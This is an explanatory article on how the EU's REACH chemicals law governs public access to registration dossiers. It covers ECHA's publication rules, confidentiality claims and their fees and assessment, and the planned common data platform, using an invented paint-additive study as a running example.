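# Confidentiality claims and public access to REACH registration data

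## What is a REACH registration dossier, and why is any of it public?

REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals) is the European Union's main law on chemicals, formally titled *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006). Before making or importing a chemical in the EU, companies must collect evidence of its effects on people and the environment and file it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), an EU body in Helsinki. ECHA publishes much of this file online for free, since 2024 in a database called ECHA CHEM. It never puts some items online, and companies can ask it to keep certain others confidential by giving reasons, which ECHA assesses.

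The Food Packaging Forum, a non-profit, describes the principle behind registration as "no data, no market". Before REACH entered into force in 2007, the roughly 100,000 chemicals that had been on the European market since before 1981 needed no routine testing, and authorities had to find grounds for suspicion themselves. REACH made companies responsible for doing that work and paying for it. The evidence in the register therefore comes from the companies, which commission tests or buy the right to use existing ones, and write the summaries.

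### Who registers, and how many have

A company must register a substance if it makes or imports at least one tonne a year. The threshold applies to each company separately, so ten importers that each bring in 900 kilograms don't have to register, even though they import nine tonnes in total. A manufacturer outside the EU can appoint an "only representative" inside it to register in place of the importers. Whichever party registers is called the registrant. Polymers are exempt from registration, as are substances used in food or medicines.

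Chemicals already on the market had staggered registration deadlines, the last of which was 31 May 2018. CHEManager's *Last REACH Registration Period Completed* reported that 13,620 companies had registered by then. Slides by an ECHA scientific officer, *Registration post 2018* (Braunschweiler, 2018), counted 88,319 registrations for 21,551 substances, with some late submissions still being processed.

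The register has grown steadily since then, although the number of substances has grown slowly. ECHA's fourth report on the operation of REACH, published in June 2026, covers 2021 to 2025. *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*, a summary by the consultancy CIRS Group, gives 18,911 initial registrations over the five years and an average of 361 new substances a year. Adding these to the 2018 count gives about 107,000 registrations and 23,400 substances. These totals are only a rough guide to the register's present size, because they leave out registrations made between the 2018 deadline and the end of 2020 and do not subtract those that companies have given up or ECHA has revoked, including British registrations that lapsed when the UK left the system.

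### What the file contains

A registration dossier is an electronic file in a standard format, IUCLID, which regulators in other countries also use. ECHA's *Dissemination and Confidentiality under the REACH Regulation* (2024), the agency's manual for registrants, describes its sections. The first sections identify the company and the substance, including its composition. The next ones cover the hazard classification, the uses and the expected exposure. The four sections after that make up most of a large dossier and cover physical and chemical properties, behaviour in the environment, toxicity to wildlife, and toxicity relevant to people. Assessment reports and guidance on safe use come near the end.

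How much testing a company must report depends on its yearly volume. HSE, the British regulator that runs the UK's version of REACH, describes the requirements as cumulative in *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, so a company in the top tonnage band must also meet the requirements of all the lower bands.

| Tonnes a year, per registrant | Annex of REACH | Examples of what the band adds |
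|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | VII | Skin irritation and skin allergy; a mutation test in bacteria; short-term tests on water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | VIII | A 28-day study in rats; a screening test for effects on reproduction; a short-term fish test |
| 100 to 1,000 | IX | A 90-day study in rats; a study of effects on unborn young; long-term tests on aquatic animals |
| Over 1,000 | X | A study that follows exposed animals and their offspring; a study of unborn young in a second species |

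A registrant at ten tonnes or more must also submit a chemical safety report, which sets out how much exposure is safe and what conditions of use will keep people below that level. Even at high tonnages, a company may not have run every test in the table, because REACH allows "adaptations". These let a company argue from tests on a similar chemical, a computer model or a lack of exposure that it does not need to run the standard test.

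ECHA checks that a dossier is complete before it issues a registration number. In 2025, according to ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the agency received 13,978 dossiers, including updates, and issued 13,600 positive registration decisions and 151 negative ones. Staff checked 31 per cent of dossiers manually. A positive decision means that the dossier contains the required information and the company has paid. ECHA assesses the science in a separate compliance check, which reaches only some dossiers. CIRS Group reports that more than 10,000 were evaluated over five years, with 1,198 decisions requiring 6,693 further items of information, and that the checks covered 34.5 per cent of substances above 100 tonnes. A published dossier is therefore often the company's account of its own chemical, before any official has examined the toxicology.

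### Filing with competitors

The 2018 count averages about four registrations per substance, so competitors regularly have to give ECHA the same evidence on the same chemical. REACH requires them to submit it jointly. ECHA describes joint submission as a fundamental principle of the law, intended to reduce costs and avoid unnecessary animal tests.

A newcomer starts by sending ECHA an inquiry. GHS Pictograms' *REACH registration step by step* describes the procedure. The company gives ECHA the identity of the substance with supporting laboratory data, the tonnage band it intends to register in, and a list of the requirements that might call for new tests on vertebrates. ECHA checks whether other companies have already registered the same substance and, if they have, passes on their contact details. The newcomer then negotiates access to their joint submission. If there is no joint submission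 and nobody else plans to register the substance, the newcomer becomes the lead registrant. ECHA received 5,131 inquiries in 2025.

The lead registrant files the classification, the study summaries and any proposals for new tests on behalf of all members. The other members file shorter dossiers with their own details, mainly their names, the composition of their version of the substance, and their tonnages. They pay for the right to rely on the shared studies, usually through a contract called a letter of access. That contract need not include a copy of the studies, so a company can register a chemical without having seen the laboratory reports on it.

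A member may file particular items separately if sharing the data would be disproportionately expensive, if it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of data, or if joint filing would force it to reveal commercially sensitive information to its rivals. But if several companies register the same substance individually, ECHA regards this as a possible breach of the duty to file jointly.

### One study in three layers

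An invented example shows how the evidence loses detail between the laboratory and the public. Suppose a manufacturer sells 300 tonnes of a paint additive a year and needs a 90-day toxicity study. It first submits a testing proposal, and ECHA asks the public whether anyone already holds suitable data. Nobody does, so ECHA approves the test and the manufacturer hires a laboratory. The laboratory feeds four groups of twenty rats each daily doses of 0, 50, 200 or 800 milligrams of the additive per kilogram of body weight.

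At 200 milligrams and above, the rats' livers contain dead cells. At 50 milligrams, three of the twenty rats have slightly enlarged livers but no dead cells, and the pathologist judges the enlargement a harmless adaptation. The laboratory concludes that 50 milligrams is the highest dose without an adverse effect.

All of this goes into the **full study report**, a document of several hundred pages that includes the measurements for each animal, the pathologist's findings for each slide, the purity of the batch and every departure from the protocol. The manufacturer paid for the report and keeps it. ECHA and national authorities can ask for it, but they do not normally receive it during registration.

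What the manufacturer files is a **robust study summary**. REACH defines this as a summary of the aims, methods, results and conclusions with enough detail for an independent assessment, so that the assessor has little need of the full report. Here it would fill a few screens in IUCLID with the test method, the doses, the number of animals, average liver weights for each group, the dose of 50 milligrams, and a sentence to the effect that the enlarged livers at that dose were adaptive. The manufacturer, or a consultant it hires, decides how much to write about those three rats. (REACH also has a plain "study summary", a shorter version for less important studies, which need only let a reader judge whether the study is relevant.)

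The public sees the **published extract**. Once the submission is complete, ECHA's software goes through the dossier field by field, removes anything withheld under the rules or under a pending or accepted confidentiality claim, and publishes the rest as web pages. ECHA warns registrants that the filter does not check the text inside a field, so if a company types its name into a field meant for publication, the name will appear online. The pages also show where the filter has removed something. For the paint additive, a visitor to ECHA CHEM would normally find most of the robust study summary. If ECHA had accepted a claim on the summary, the visitor would still find the result.

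The visitor would also find the safe level that the manufacturer derived from the study. With ECHA's usual default factors, the calculation for the general public divides the dose of 50 milligrams by 4 for the difference in metabolism that goes with body size, by 2.5 for other differences between rats and humans, by 10 for variation among people, and by 2 because 90 days is much shorter than a lifetime:

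50 ÷ (4 × 2.5 × 10 × 2) = 0.25 milligrams per kilogram per day

A toxicologist who took the enlarged livers for early damage would treat 50 milligrams as a harmful dose, divide by a further factor, commonly 3, and arrive at about 0.08. Nothing in the bare result suggests that anyone had to make a judgement, but a toxicologist with the robust study summary can see that someone did and can redo the arithmetic. To decide whether the judgement was right, they would want the data on the three rats, which are in the full study report.

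### The case for publishing and the case for secrecy

Some REACH registration data is public so that EU citizens can make informed decisions about using chemicals to which they may be exposed. Recital 117, in the preamble to REACH, gives this reason and proposes free and easy access to "basic data", including brief profiles of hazardous properties. Article 77(2)(e) requires ECHA to maintain databases on all registered substances and publish specified information from them online, free of charge, unless it has accepted a company's reasons for confidentiality. People have to request the other information in the databases.

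That reasoning fits the extract better than the full report. A painter who wants a safer product needs to know the hazard and the precautions. Someone who wants to check whether the manufacturer correctly interpreted the liver findings from its rat studies needs much more information, and recital 117 does not specifically address that need. Specialists have still found uses for the published data. ECHA, for example, adds dossier data to the QSAR Toolbox, free software that predicts a chemical's properties from its structure, which can save a company from having to run a new test.

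REACH also protects some information that companies have reasons to keep confidential. Under Article 118 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, disclosure normally counts as harm to commercial interests if it reveals the full composition of a mixture, the precise use or tonnage of a substance, or the links between a manufacturer or importer and its distributors or customers. ECHA may release such details when urgent action is essential to protect health, safety or the environment.

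A rival could use much of the information in a registration dossier. Tonnages reveal the size of a market and a seller's share of it, and a customer list shows whom to contact. A competent chemist may need only the chemical name of a new ingredient to start copying it, and the impurities can hint at how the maker produces it. The studies are also expensive. A long animal study can cost several hundred thousand euros, and a company that has paid for one does not want a competitor to use a free summary to register the same chemical in another country.

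Article 119 lists the information that ECHA always publishes and, separately, the information that it publishes unless a registrant successfully claims confidentiality. Two further laws apply to documents that ECHA does not put online.

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents, gives citizens and residents a right to request documents from EU institutions. Article 118 of REACH extends this right to documents held by ECHA. ECHA can refuse a request if disclosure would harm commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

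The Aarhus Regulation (Regulation 1367/2006) applies a 1998 international convention on public access to environmental information to EU bodies. When the requested information relates to emissions into the environment, the regulation treats the public interest in disclosure as overriding, so EU bodies cannot refuse the request on the ground of commercial harm.

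## What must ECHA publish, and what may it hold back?

The two lists in Article 119 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* and the sensitive details named in Article 118 do not cover everything in a dossier. ECHA treats many of the remaining items as volunteered, so it publishes them unless the registrant has flagged them as confidential.

The table uses the invented paint additive as its example where possible. The safety data sheet in the second and fourth rows describes a chemical's hazards and how to use it safely, and suppliers of hazardous chemicals give it to their customers.

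| Class | What it covers | Example | Can the company keep it offline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always published, Article 119(1) | Hazard classification; physical and chemical data; behaviour in the environment; the result of each toxicity study; safe levels; guidance on safe use | The dose of 50 milligrams from the rat study | No, ECHA disregards any claim |
| Published unless ECHA accepts a claim, Article 119(2) | Study summaries; total tonnage band; trade names; purity and hazardous impurities, if they affect the classification; other information in the safety data sheet; some chemical names | The robust study summary that describes the rats' livers | Yes, if ECHA accepts its reasons |
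| Disclosure normally presumed harmful, Article 118(2) | Full composition of a mixture; precise use; precise tonnage; links with distributors and customers | The 300 tonnes that the manufacturer sells in a year | Yes, the law already presumes harm |
| Volunteered, on none of the lists | Other items that the registrant has not flagged | The name of a company whose substance needs no safety data sheet | Yes, by setting a flag, with no fee |

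Some facts appear in two rows at different levels of precision. The law presumes that an exact tonnage is sensitive, but the total tonnage band is public unless a company successfully objects. It also presumes that a precise use is sensitive, but the broader description of uses in a safety data sheet is public by default.

ECHA must publish the systematic name of a substance in any of the hazard classes listed in Article 119(1), which include cancer and damage to fertility. A company can claim confidentiality for such a name only if the substance was new to the market, in which case the protection lasts six years, or if it is used only in research or as an intermediate (a chemical that a factory uses up in making another). No provision requires ECHA to publish the name of a substance that is outside those hazard classes and also missing from EINECS, the EU's inventory of chemicals marketed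 before 1981, so the registrant can withhold it with a flag and a one-sentence explanation. Registrants usually classify their own substances, so a company that judges its new chemical harmless can also keep its name secret more easily.

ECHA never puts certain other parts of the file online, whatever the registrant chooses. They include the chemical safety report, all attachments, the concentrations in a composition, the name of the laboratory that ran a study, and the registrant's written justification for each safe level. For the paint additive, a visitor to the website would see the factors of 4, 2.5, 10 and 2 but not the manufacturer's reasons for choosing them. People can still request the missing material through an access-to-documents request.

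REACH allows ECHA to disclose protected information in two further ways. The first is the emergency exception in Article 118. After a factory fire, for example, ECHA could reveal a mixture's full composition or its buyers' names, although the article does not require this.

Article 120 allows ECHA to share confidential information with foreign governments and international organisations, but only under an agreement with the EU. The agreement must be for cooperation on chemicals legislation, and the recipient must protect the information as agreed. A foreign regulator could therefore read parts of a dossier that are withheld from the European public.

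### From the dossier to the web page

Once a dossier has passed the completeness check and the company has paid its fees, including any for confidentiality claims, ECHA publishes as soon as it technically can. It does so for every registrant, including ordinary members of a joint submission and companies that register only intermediates. In the early years, registrants could review their pages before they went online. According to ECHA's *Report from the advisory group on dissemination* (2013), the group, which advised the agency's management board, endorsed phasing out that review because it delayed publication. Registrants can now use a tool in IUCLID to simulate what the public will see.

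The software that filters the dossier has a separate rule for each field. The confidentiality flags, conditions such as the type of substance, and sometimes the contents of other fields determine whether the software keeps the field as the company wrote it, alters it, or removes it. In a registration number such as 01-0000012345-67-0089, for example, the last four digits identify the individual registrant. If the company has claimed confidentiality for its name but not for its number, the public page shows 01-0000012345-67-xxxx.

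The rules apply regardless of what the text means, so a company can reveal a name it has claimed as confidential by typing a contact address into the guidance on safe use. ECHA offers other fields for remarks that only the authorities should read, and suggests using one of them for the names of the firms that supplied the laboratory animals and their cages.

The software attaches the finished web pages to the substance's page, which ECHA calls a dashboard. The dashboard collects the substance's names and numbers from every source ECHA holds, including other registrants' dossiers and lists kept under other laws. A flag protects one item in one dossier, so an item that one company has successfully claimed as confidential may still appear because a competitor did not claim it.

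When a company updates its registration, the new dossier replaces the old one on the website, and only the confidentiality flags in the new version count. A registrant that forgets to repeat an earlier claim may therefore publish something it had kept secret for years, even though repeating the claim would have been free. The claim on the tonnage band is especially easy to lose, because the registrant sets it while creating the dossier and IUCLID does not store it with the rest of the substance data. If a company rewrites its account of a study, the public page shows only the new account. ECHA said in 2013 that it intended to publish a "dissemination history" for each substance.

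The published pages show whether a company never provided a piece of information or the filter removed it, and they give the reason for any removal. Otherwise, someone checking a dossier could not tell whether an empty field meant that nobody ran the test or that the company had hidden the summary. ECHA makes an exception for uses, which it removes without a label. If a manufacturer has found that its paint additive also works in batteries, it may need to keep the existence of that use secret, and a label saying "use withheld" would alert competitors. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the published list of uses is complete.

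ECHA publishes less about new chemicals that companies notified under Directive 67/548/EEC, which preceded REACH. REACH counts those notifications as registrations, but ECHA treats them more leniently, partly because the old files were in a different format and partly because the directive kept some items private that REACH makes public. Confidentiality claims accepted under the directive remain valid without a fee, although ECHA still checks whether the information has become public elsewhere and can reject a claim if it has. This treatment could last indefinitely, but it ends when the company updates its registration because its volume has reached the next tonnage threshold, or when it proposes a test that requires a public consultation. From then on, the ordinary rules apply to every update.

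### How more of the file came online

For more than a year after the first dossiers appeared online, the public could not find out which companies had registered which chemicals. Tracy described the situation in April 2012 in *A ray of sunlight up ahead*, a post for the US campaign group Environmental Defense Fund. By then ECHA had published 92 per cent of more than 27,000 dossiers, covering over 4,300 chemicals. The pages lacked the registrants' names, the tonnage bands and the result of the PBT assessment, which establishes whether a chemical is persistent (lasts in the environment), bioaccumulative (builds up in living things) and toxic.

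Tracy found these gaps puzzling, given how clearly REACH sorts most information. The law was less clear about names, because neither list in Article 119 mentions the registrant. The second list includes information "contained in the safety data sheet", which has to identify the supplier. The European Commission's staff therefore concluded that the registrant's name was public unless ECHA accepted a confidentiality claim, as *ECHA to publish more information on chemical substances* reported. ECHA adopted this interpretation. European campaign groups, including ClientEarth, had meanwhile sued ECHA to obtain names and production volumes.

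ECHA does not receive safety data sheets, which pass between suppliers and customers, so it had to work out which dossier fields held the same information. It also had to change its software and give companies time to add confidentiality claims. The tonnage bands went online in July 2012. In November ECHA began to publish company names, registration numbers and PBT results. It also started to show whether the company had carried out a chemical safety assessment, and gave more detail on how companies had derived their safe levels. All of this followed from a new reading of Article 119, whose text had not changed.

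The advisory group reported in 2013 that it had seen no sign of registrants systematically claiming confidentiality where a substance needed no safety data sheet, even though a claim would have been free. This is mild evidence that some of the earlier secrecy had been of little value to the companies it protected.

Exposure scenarios, which describe how to use a chemical so that exposure stays at a safe level, took longer to become public. Companies attach them to safety data sheets. In 2013 ECHA held them only inside chemical safety reports, which companies structured in different ways. The version in a report could also differ from the one customers received. IUCLID now has separate fields for exposure scenarios, and under ECHA's 2024 manual certain parts of them are public unless the agency accepts a confidentiality claim.

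The next large change was to the website. On 19 May 2023, ECHA stopped updating its old pages on registered substances, known as factsheets. The replacement, ECHA CHEM, opened on 30 January 2024 with information from more than 100,000 registrations, according to National Law Review's *ECHA’s New Database for Chemicals Includes Information from all REACH Registrations* (2024). Anyone who relied on the factsheets during those eight months would have missed new or updated registrations. The old site combined all the registrations for a substance into one dossier, but ECHA CHEM publishes each dossier separately. Readers can now see which registrant submitted each item, unless the name is confidential.

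In May 2025 ECHA added its inventory of hazard classifications to ECHA CHEM. The inventory covers around 350,000 substances and seven million classifications from companies, according to Indian Chemical News' *ECHA integrates classification and labelling inventory information into its chemical database* (2025). Most of those substances have no REACH registration, so the inventory may be the only place where the public can learn how a supplier classifies them. In September 2025 the agency added overviews of what authorities are doing about particular chemicals, according to Textination's *Third expansion of ECHA’s new chemicals database* (2025). The old platforms have now closed, and the Nanotechnology Industries Association describes ECHA CHEM as the only source of public REACH registration data. Some of the same data also appear in OECD's *eChemPortal*, a free international search service,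 whose latest update brought in about 5,000 revised registrations.

Company names are also due to appear in the classification inventory, because the EU has amended its law on classifying and labelling chemicals. ECHA gave companies until 30 June 2026 to ask for their names to be kept confidential, according to an ECHA notice reproduced in the newsletter of BIVDA, a British trade association for makers of diagnostic tests.

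### A common database for the authorities

REACH is one of many EU laws that require companies to submit data on chemicals. Pesticide makers, for example, file with the food safety authority and drug makers with the medicines agency, and each body has had its own data formats and sharing conditions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires ECHA to combine these data in a common data platform on chemicals. The platform must open by 2 January 2029 and include the REACH registration dossiers from the start, along with older dossiers and the parts the public cannot see.

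The regulation lets "authorities" (the European Commission, the EU agencies concerned and the competent authorities of member states) read everything on the platform. The public may read everything except data that are not public under the law for which the company originally submitted them. For REACH data, Article 119 therefore still determines what the public can see online, and officials gain the most access.

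Suppose the paint additive also turns up in food packaging, and ECHA has accepted a confidentiality claim on the summary of the rat study. A toxicologist at the food safety authority could read the summary on the platform and use it in an assessment, because authorities may use the data for any activity that supports EU law and policy. The platform would not normally contain the full study report, because the manufacturer did not have to submit it with the registration.

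Authorities may not reuse the data to fulfil a company's legal obligations, except where existing laws already provide for sharing. A newcomer therefore can't avoid paying for a study by pointing out that the authorities already have a rival's copy. An authority also may not publish withheld data without the consent of the "originator", which the regulation defines as the public body responsible for assessing confidentiality under the original law, not the company. For REACH registrations that body is ECHA, so the food safety authority would need ECHA's permission to publish the rat study summary.

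This arrangement carries existing secrecy over to the new platform. According to the regulation's preamble, some data are unavailable to the public although nobody has assessed whether they are confidential, and these stay off the public side because they could be commercially sensitive. People can still request them under Regulation 1049/2001 from the body that supplied them to the platform. Emergency powers to release information still apply only to data submitted under the law that grants them. ECHA can therefore use the exception in Article 118 to release REACH data, but not information that a company submitted under a different act.

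The regulation's separate requirement to announce studies in advance may do more for public scrutiny. From 2 November 2027, a company that commissions a study for a regulatory dossier or safety assessment must notify ECHA without delay of the chemical, the laboratory, the scope of the study and the planned dates. The laboratory must send its own notification. If the company later leaves an unwelcome result out of its dossier, officials will have two records that the study was planned.

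Authorities will be able to see the notifications immediately. The public has to wait until ECHA receives the related dossier, and ECHA will then leave out anything that is confidential in that dossier. If the company never files the dossier, the notification stays secret. The duty to notify studies applies to laboratories outside the EU only where an agreement with their country provides for it. Enforcement is also weaker than in EU food law, under which failing to notify a study has consequences for the company's application. The chemicals regulation leaves penalties to the member states and does not make market access depend on notification.

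## How does a company claim confidentiality, and how is the claim judged?

A company claims confidentiality while preparing its registration dossier. Suppose the maker of the paint additive wants to keep its robust summary of the 90-day rat study off ECHA's website, so that only the result appears there. In IUCLID, the company clicks a flag beside the study record, selects "CBI" (confidential business information) and types its reasons into a box. If it leaves the box empty, ECHA's submission system rejects the whole dossier.

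In a joint submission, only the lead registrant has to claim confidentiality for a study summary, because the other members' dossiers do not contain it. The chemical name is in every member's dossier, so each member has to claim it as confidential and pay the fee. ECHA therefore advises members to agree beforehand on what they want to keep confidential.

### The written justification

For any item in Article 119(2), ECHA expects the company to cover four points:

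- The information is not public or generally known in the industry.
- The company has a commercial interest in keeping it secret. Simply calling it a business secret is not enough.
- The company has taken specific measures to protect it.
- Publication could harm that commercial interest, and the company can explain how.

ECHA derived these requirements from EU case law and from the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. It wants two or three sentences on each element and no more than a page in total.

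ECHA's manual includes a model justification in which a fictional maker of thin-film coatings claims confidentiality for a chemical name. The company says it spent a lot of time and money finding the substance by adding different organic groups to a plastic monomer, and that the resulting properties are the company's main advantage in the market. It argues that competitors who knew the name could copy the product without repeating the experiments. They could also work out which alternatives the company had tried and where its research was heading.

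The argument is clear and plausible, but it contains no sales figures, loss estimates or supporting documents. It mentions "due measures of protection" without describing any, although ECHA's own instructions call for specifics. ECHA searches some databases to see whether the information is already public, but otherwise judges a claim solely on the written justification. A company whose justification is as well written as the model can therefore probably succeed without proving the facts it relies on.

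### What a claim costs

The fee depends on the item, the size of the company and whether it registers alone or jointly. The lowest fee in each range below is for a micro-enterprise (a firm with fewer than ten staff) in a joint submission, and the highest is for a large company registering alone. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2067* raised the standard fees by 19.5 per cent from 5 November 2025, in line with inflation from 2021 to 2023, but left the fees for small and medium-sized companies unchanged.

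| Item | Fee in January 2024 (euros) | Fee since 5 November 2025 (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Each study summary | 183 to 4,892 | 183 to 5,846 |
| Purity and hazardous impurities | 183 to 4,892 | 183 to 5,846 |
| Safety data sheet information, including the company's name | 122 to 3,261 | 122 to 3,897 |
| Tonnage band | 61 to 1,631 | 61 to 1,949 |
| Trade names | 61 to 1,631 | 61 to 1,949 |
| Chemical name | 61 to 1,631 | 61 to 1,949 |

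If the maker of the paint additive is a large company that registers alone, and it wants to hide its name, its tonnage band and two study summaries, the January 2024 rates give:

3,261 + 1,631 + (2 × 4,892) = 14,676 euros

At the current rates, the same claims cost:

3,897 + 1,949 + (2 × 5,846) = 17,538 euros

That is more than the 14,939 euros the company pays to register the substance itself at 100 to 1,000 tonnes. In a joint submission, the four claims would cost it 13,152 euros. A micro-enterprise in a joint submission would pay 549 euros.

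ECHA charges separately for each study summary, so a large company registering alone would pay 58,460 euros to hide ten of them. But one fee covers all the safety data sheet information, so a company that has paid to hide its name can also ask ECHA to withhold its registration number, uses and exposure scenarios at no extra cost. The fees therefore discourage companies from hiding a whole set of toxicology summaries, but give them little reason to limit their claims on safety data sheet information. Even for study summaries, the fee is small compared with the cost of a long animal study.

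Companies currently declare their own size, and ECHA checks it afterwards. From 5 February 2027, a company that wants a reduced fee will have to apply for recognition of its size at least two months before it submits the dossier.

### The five-step assessment

ECHA assesses every claim on an item in Article 119(2). The assessment has five steps:

1. ECHA checks that the item meets the conditions for the relevant category, such as the limits on claims for the names of hazardous substances.
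2. If the claim concerns a chemical name, ECHA checks that the company has supplied an adequate public name, which is a partly masked version to publish in its place.
3. ECHA checks whether the information is already public.
4. ECHA decides whether the company has given good reasons for its commercial interest, including why the information is valuable and how the company protects it.
5. ECHA decides whether the company has explained the potential harm and how publication would cause it.

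For the third step, the manual lists databases that ECHA may search, such as eChemPortal and GESTIS, a German database of hazardous substances. Most contain chemical safety data. The US National Library of Medicine retired one of them, Toxnet, in 2019, more than four years before ECHA issued this version of the manual. The list includes no patent database or supplier's catalogue, so a company's secret could appear in its patents and still pass this check.

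For the last two steps, ECHA has published factors that help or weaken a claim. The table gives the main ones.

| Item | Helps the claim | Weakens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Study summary | The study was expensive for a company of that size; publication would conflict with intellectual property rights; the summary adds little to the result | The study is already published; readers need the summary to interpret the result; a company submitted the study for registration at least 12 years ago |
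| Company name | The company uses a representative to hide its identity from co-registrants, or does not supply the substance directly | The company supplies the substance directly through a simple supply chain |
| Tonnage band | There are few competitors; the band is narrow, such as 1 to 10 tonnes | The joint submission has many members |
| Trade name | The market is so small that outsiders could identify customers | Trade names are generally public anyway |
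| Chemical name | The company, especially a small one, depends on an innovative niche product | ECHA needs to consult the public about a proposed test |

ECHA could accept or reject the claim on the rat study. If the maker of the paint additive is a small firm, the cost of the study supports its claim. But the summary is highly relevant to interpreting the result, because it shows that three rats had enlarged livers at the dose the company calls harmless. ECHA does not say how much weight each factor carries. It considers the public's interest mainly through factors like the summary's relevance, because none of the five steps directly weighs the harm to the company against the value of the information to the public.

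If ECHA initially finds the claim insufficient, it explains why and gives the company one chance to resubmit the dossier with a better justification. During the final assessment, staff may also contact the company informally to clarify a point. According to ECHA's *Report on the Operation of REACH and CLP 2016* (2016), the agency accepted 75 per cent of claims after the first assessment and asked for more information on the other 25 per cent. The overall acceptance rate was 85 per cent, so about two in five of the claims that needed more information were eventually accepted. The rest were withdrawn or rejected, mainly because the information was already public or the justification was too weak.

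### When ECHA refuses

ECHA keeps the information offline while it assesses a claim, so even a claim that fails delays publication. If ECHA rejects all or part of the claim, the company has two months to ask for a review, and ECHA then has two months to decide. The information stays unpublished throughout, so a review can add four months to the delay.

A company that loses the review can take ECHA to the General Court of the European Union or, where appropriate, complain to the European Ombudsman. An action in the General Court does not automatically suspend ECHA's decision, so the company would also have to ask for an interim order to prevent publication. The Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies, can criticise ECHA and recommend a remedy but cannot overturn its decision.

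Companies rarely contest a rejection. ECHA received only three requests for a review between 2011 and its 2016 report. If 15 per cent of the roughly 2,300 claims made by then had failed, that would be about 345 rejections. Some companies may have realised their case was weak, and others may have decided that confidentiality was not worth more paperwork.

One registrant did complain to the European Ombudsman, although its complaint arose from an access-to-documents request, not the review procedure (European Ombudsman, 2013, decision on complaint 1826/2010/VL). The registrant, a German company acting for its chemical subsidiaries, had registered a substance in January 2010. On 12 May, during a public consultation intended to avoid unnecessary animal testing, somebody asked ECHA for documents about the substance. ECHA did not tell the company until 31 May, and asked for a reply by 4 June.

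The company objected that its dossier was a valuable asset and that competitors with later registration deadlines could take advantage of its work. It also asked for the name of the person who had made the request, so that it could deal with them directly. ECHA withheld the study summaries, trade names and uses whose release the company had opposed, but released the information that Article 119(1) makes public without exception. It told the company about the decision nearly two weeks after making it. ECHA then mistook the company's letter of complaint for a staff member's personal mail and did not register it until that person returned from holiday.

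The company then argued that some of the "results" ECHA had released were really study summaries. REACH defines a study summary but not a result. ECHA reasoned that a result must be narrower than a summary, and so leaves out the study's aims, methods and conclusions. The agency had sorted the dossier's fields on that basis after consulting industry, campaign groups and others in 2009. In December 2013, more than three years after the complaint, the European Ombudsman closed the case, finding no maladministration.

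If the company had won on this point, ECHA might have had to let registrants pay to keep more of each study record confidential. The outcome left ECHA's division of these records unchanged.

### How long the protection lasts

The six-year protection for the name of a new hazardous substance starts on the date ECHA assigns the registration number. If ECHA assigned the number on 1 March 2021, the protection ends on 1 March 2027, even if the name is still commercially valuable as a secret. When companies use a hazardous substance only in research or as an intermediate, its name can stay confidential indefinitely, but ECHA may reassess the claim if it finds signs that the company has described the use incorrectly.

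Other accepted claims do not expire unless the company proposes a date or event that will end the protection, and it has little reason to do so.

A confidentiality claim can keep a study summary offline after its commercial value has fallen. Under REACH, other companies may use a summary to register a substance without paying for it 12 years after it was submitted. ECHA counts this against a new claim on an old study, but a claim it has already accepted does not lapse automatically after 12 years.

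Protection can also end early, because ECHA may publish the information if another registrant has not claimed it as confidential or has a claim that expires. ECHA says it cannot warn the company whose claim is still valid.

### How many claims companies make

By April 2012 companies had made about 1,750 confidentiality claims, or roughly six per 100 dossiers. In January 2016 ECHA counted about 2,300 claims in a database of close to 50,000 dossiers, or between four and five per 100. Most of these claims concerned chemical names, safety data sheet information and tonnage bands. Claims on safety data sheet information had increased substantially after ECHA began publishing registrants' names in 2012, but companies had claimed confidentiality for their names in only about 600 dossiers.

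The 85 per cent acceptance rate is more than ten years old and may not describe how ECHA treats claims today. ECHA issued 100 decisions on confidentiality requests in 2025, but its table of indicators for that year does not separate acceptances from rejections. ECHA's *Annual Report 2023* lists the assessment of claims among the year's completed work without giving a number.

*10 years in* (2017), by the environmental law group ClientEarth, reports some higher counts. A search of ECHA's database on 11 October 2017 found 1,048 substances with at least one accepted claim. A search for confidential tonnages returned 4,757 results, and a search for cases where companies had hidden whether they had done a chemical safety assessment returned 800.

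These figures probably do not all count the same thing. The tonnage search alone returned about twice as many results as ECHA's total for claims of every kind 21 months earlier, possibly because it included tonnage flags for intermediates, which companies can add without paying a fee. The 4,757 results are therefore not a reliable count of the claims that ECHA had assessed and accepted.

### Does ECHA accept claims too easily?

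ClientEarth regards the 85 per cent acceptance rate as a sign of weak scrutiny, but its main objection is that nobody outside ECHA can check its decisions. When ECHA accepts a claim, the website marks the field as confidential but does not explain why. ClientEarth wants ECHA to publish the reason for each claim, the harm that disclosure would cause, and the legal basis and decision, so that others can challenge it. The review procedure does not help them, because it exists for companies whose claims ECHA has rejected.

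A high acceptance rate could mean that ECHA accepts poor arguments, or that companies avoid claims they expect to lose, since ECHA publishes its criteria and charges for claims. An outsider would have to read a sample of the accepted justifications to tell which.

Publishing the full justifications could give away some of the secrets they are meant to protect. ECHA's model justification, for instance, describes how the fictional coatings company discovered its product. But ECHA could publish a short statement, such as "would reveal the manufacturing process", without that risk. This would partly meet ClientEarth's demand and show which arguments succeed most often.

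ClientEarth also wants a stricter test, under which information could be withheld only if disclosing it would cause actual and serious harm. It relies on court rulings about exceptions to the public's right to request documents. Article 119(2) of REACH, which governs publication on the website, requires only that publication be "potentially harmful". The legislators therefore set a fairly low threshold for keeping information off the website, and ECHA could not adopt ClientEarth's test without departing from that wording.

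Industry argues that companies need predictable protection because they cannot make information secret again once it is online. They also have to decide whether to pay for a study or develop a new substance long before they know what ECHA will publish. After the change in 2012, for example, companies that had registered when ECHA did not publish their names had to make a claim to keep them offline. The company in the Ombudsman case also raised the concern that competitors can study early registrants' published data before filing their own dossiers.

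ECHA answered in that case that competitors cannot simply copy a published dossier. To use the data in a REACH registration, they must have the full study report or permission to refer to it. This is a good answer within the EU, but it does not cover registrations in other countries.

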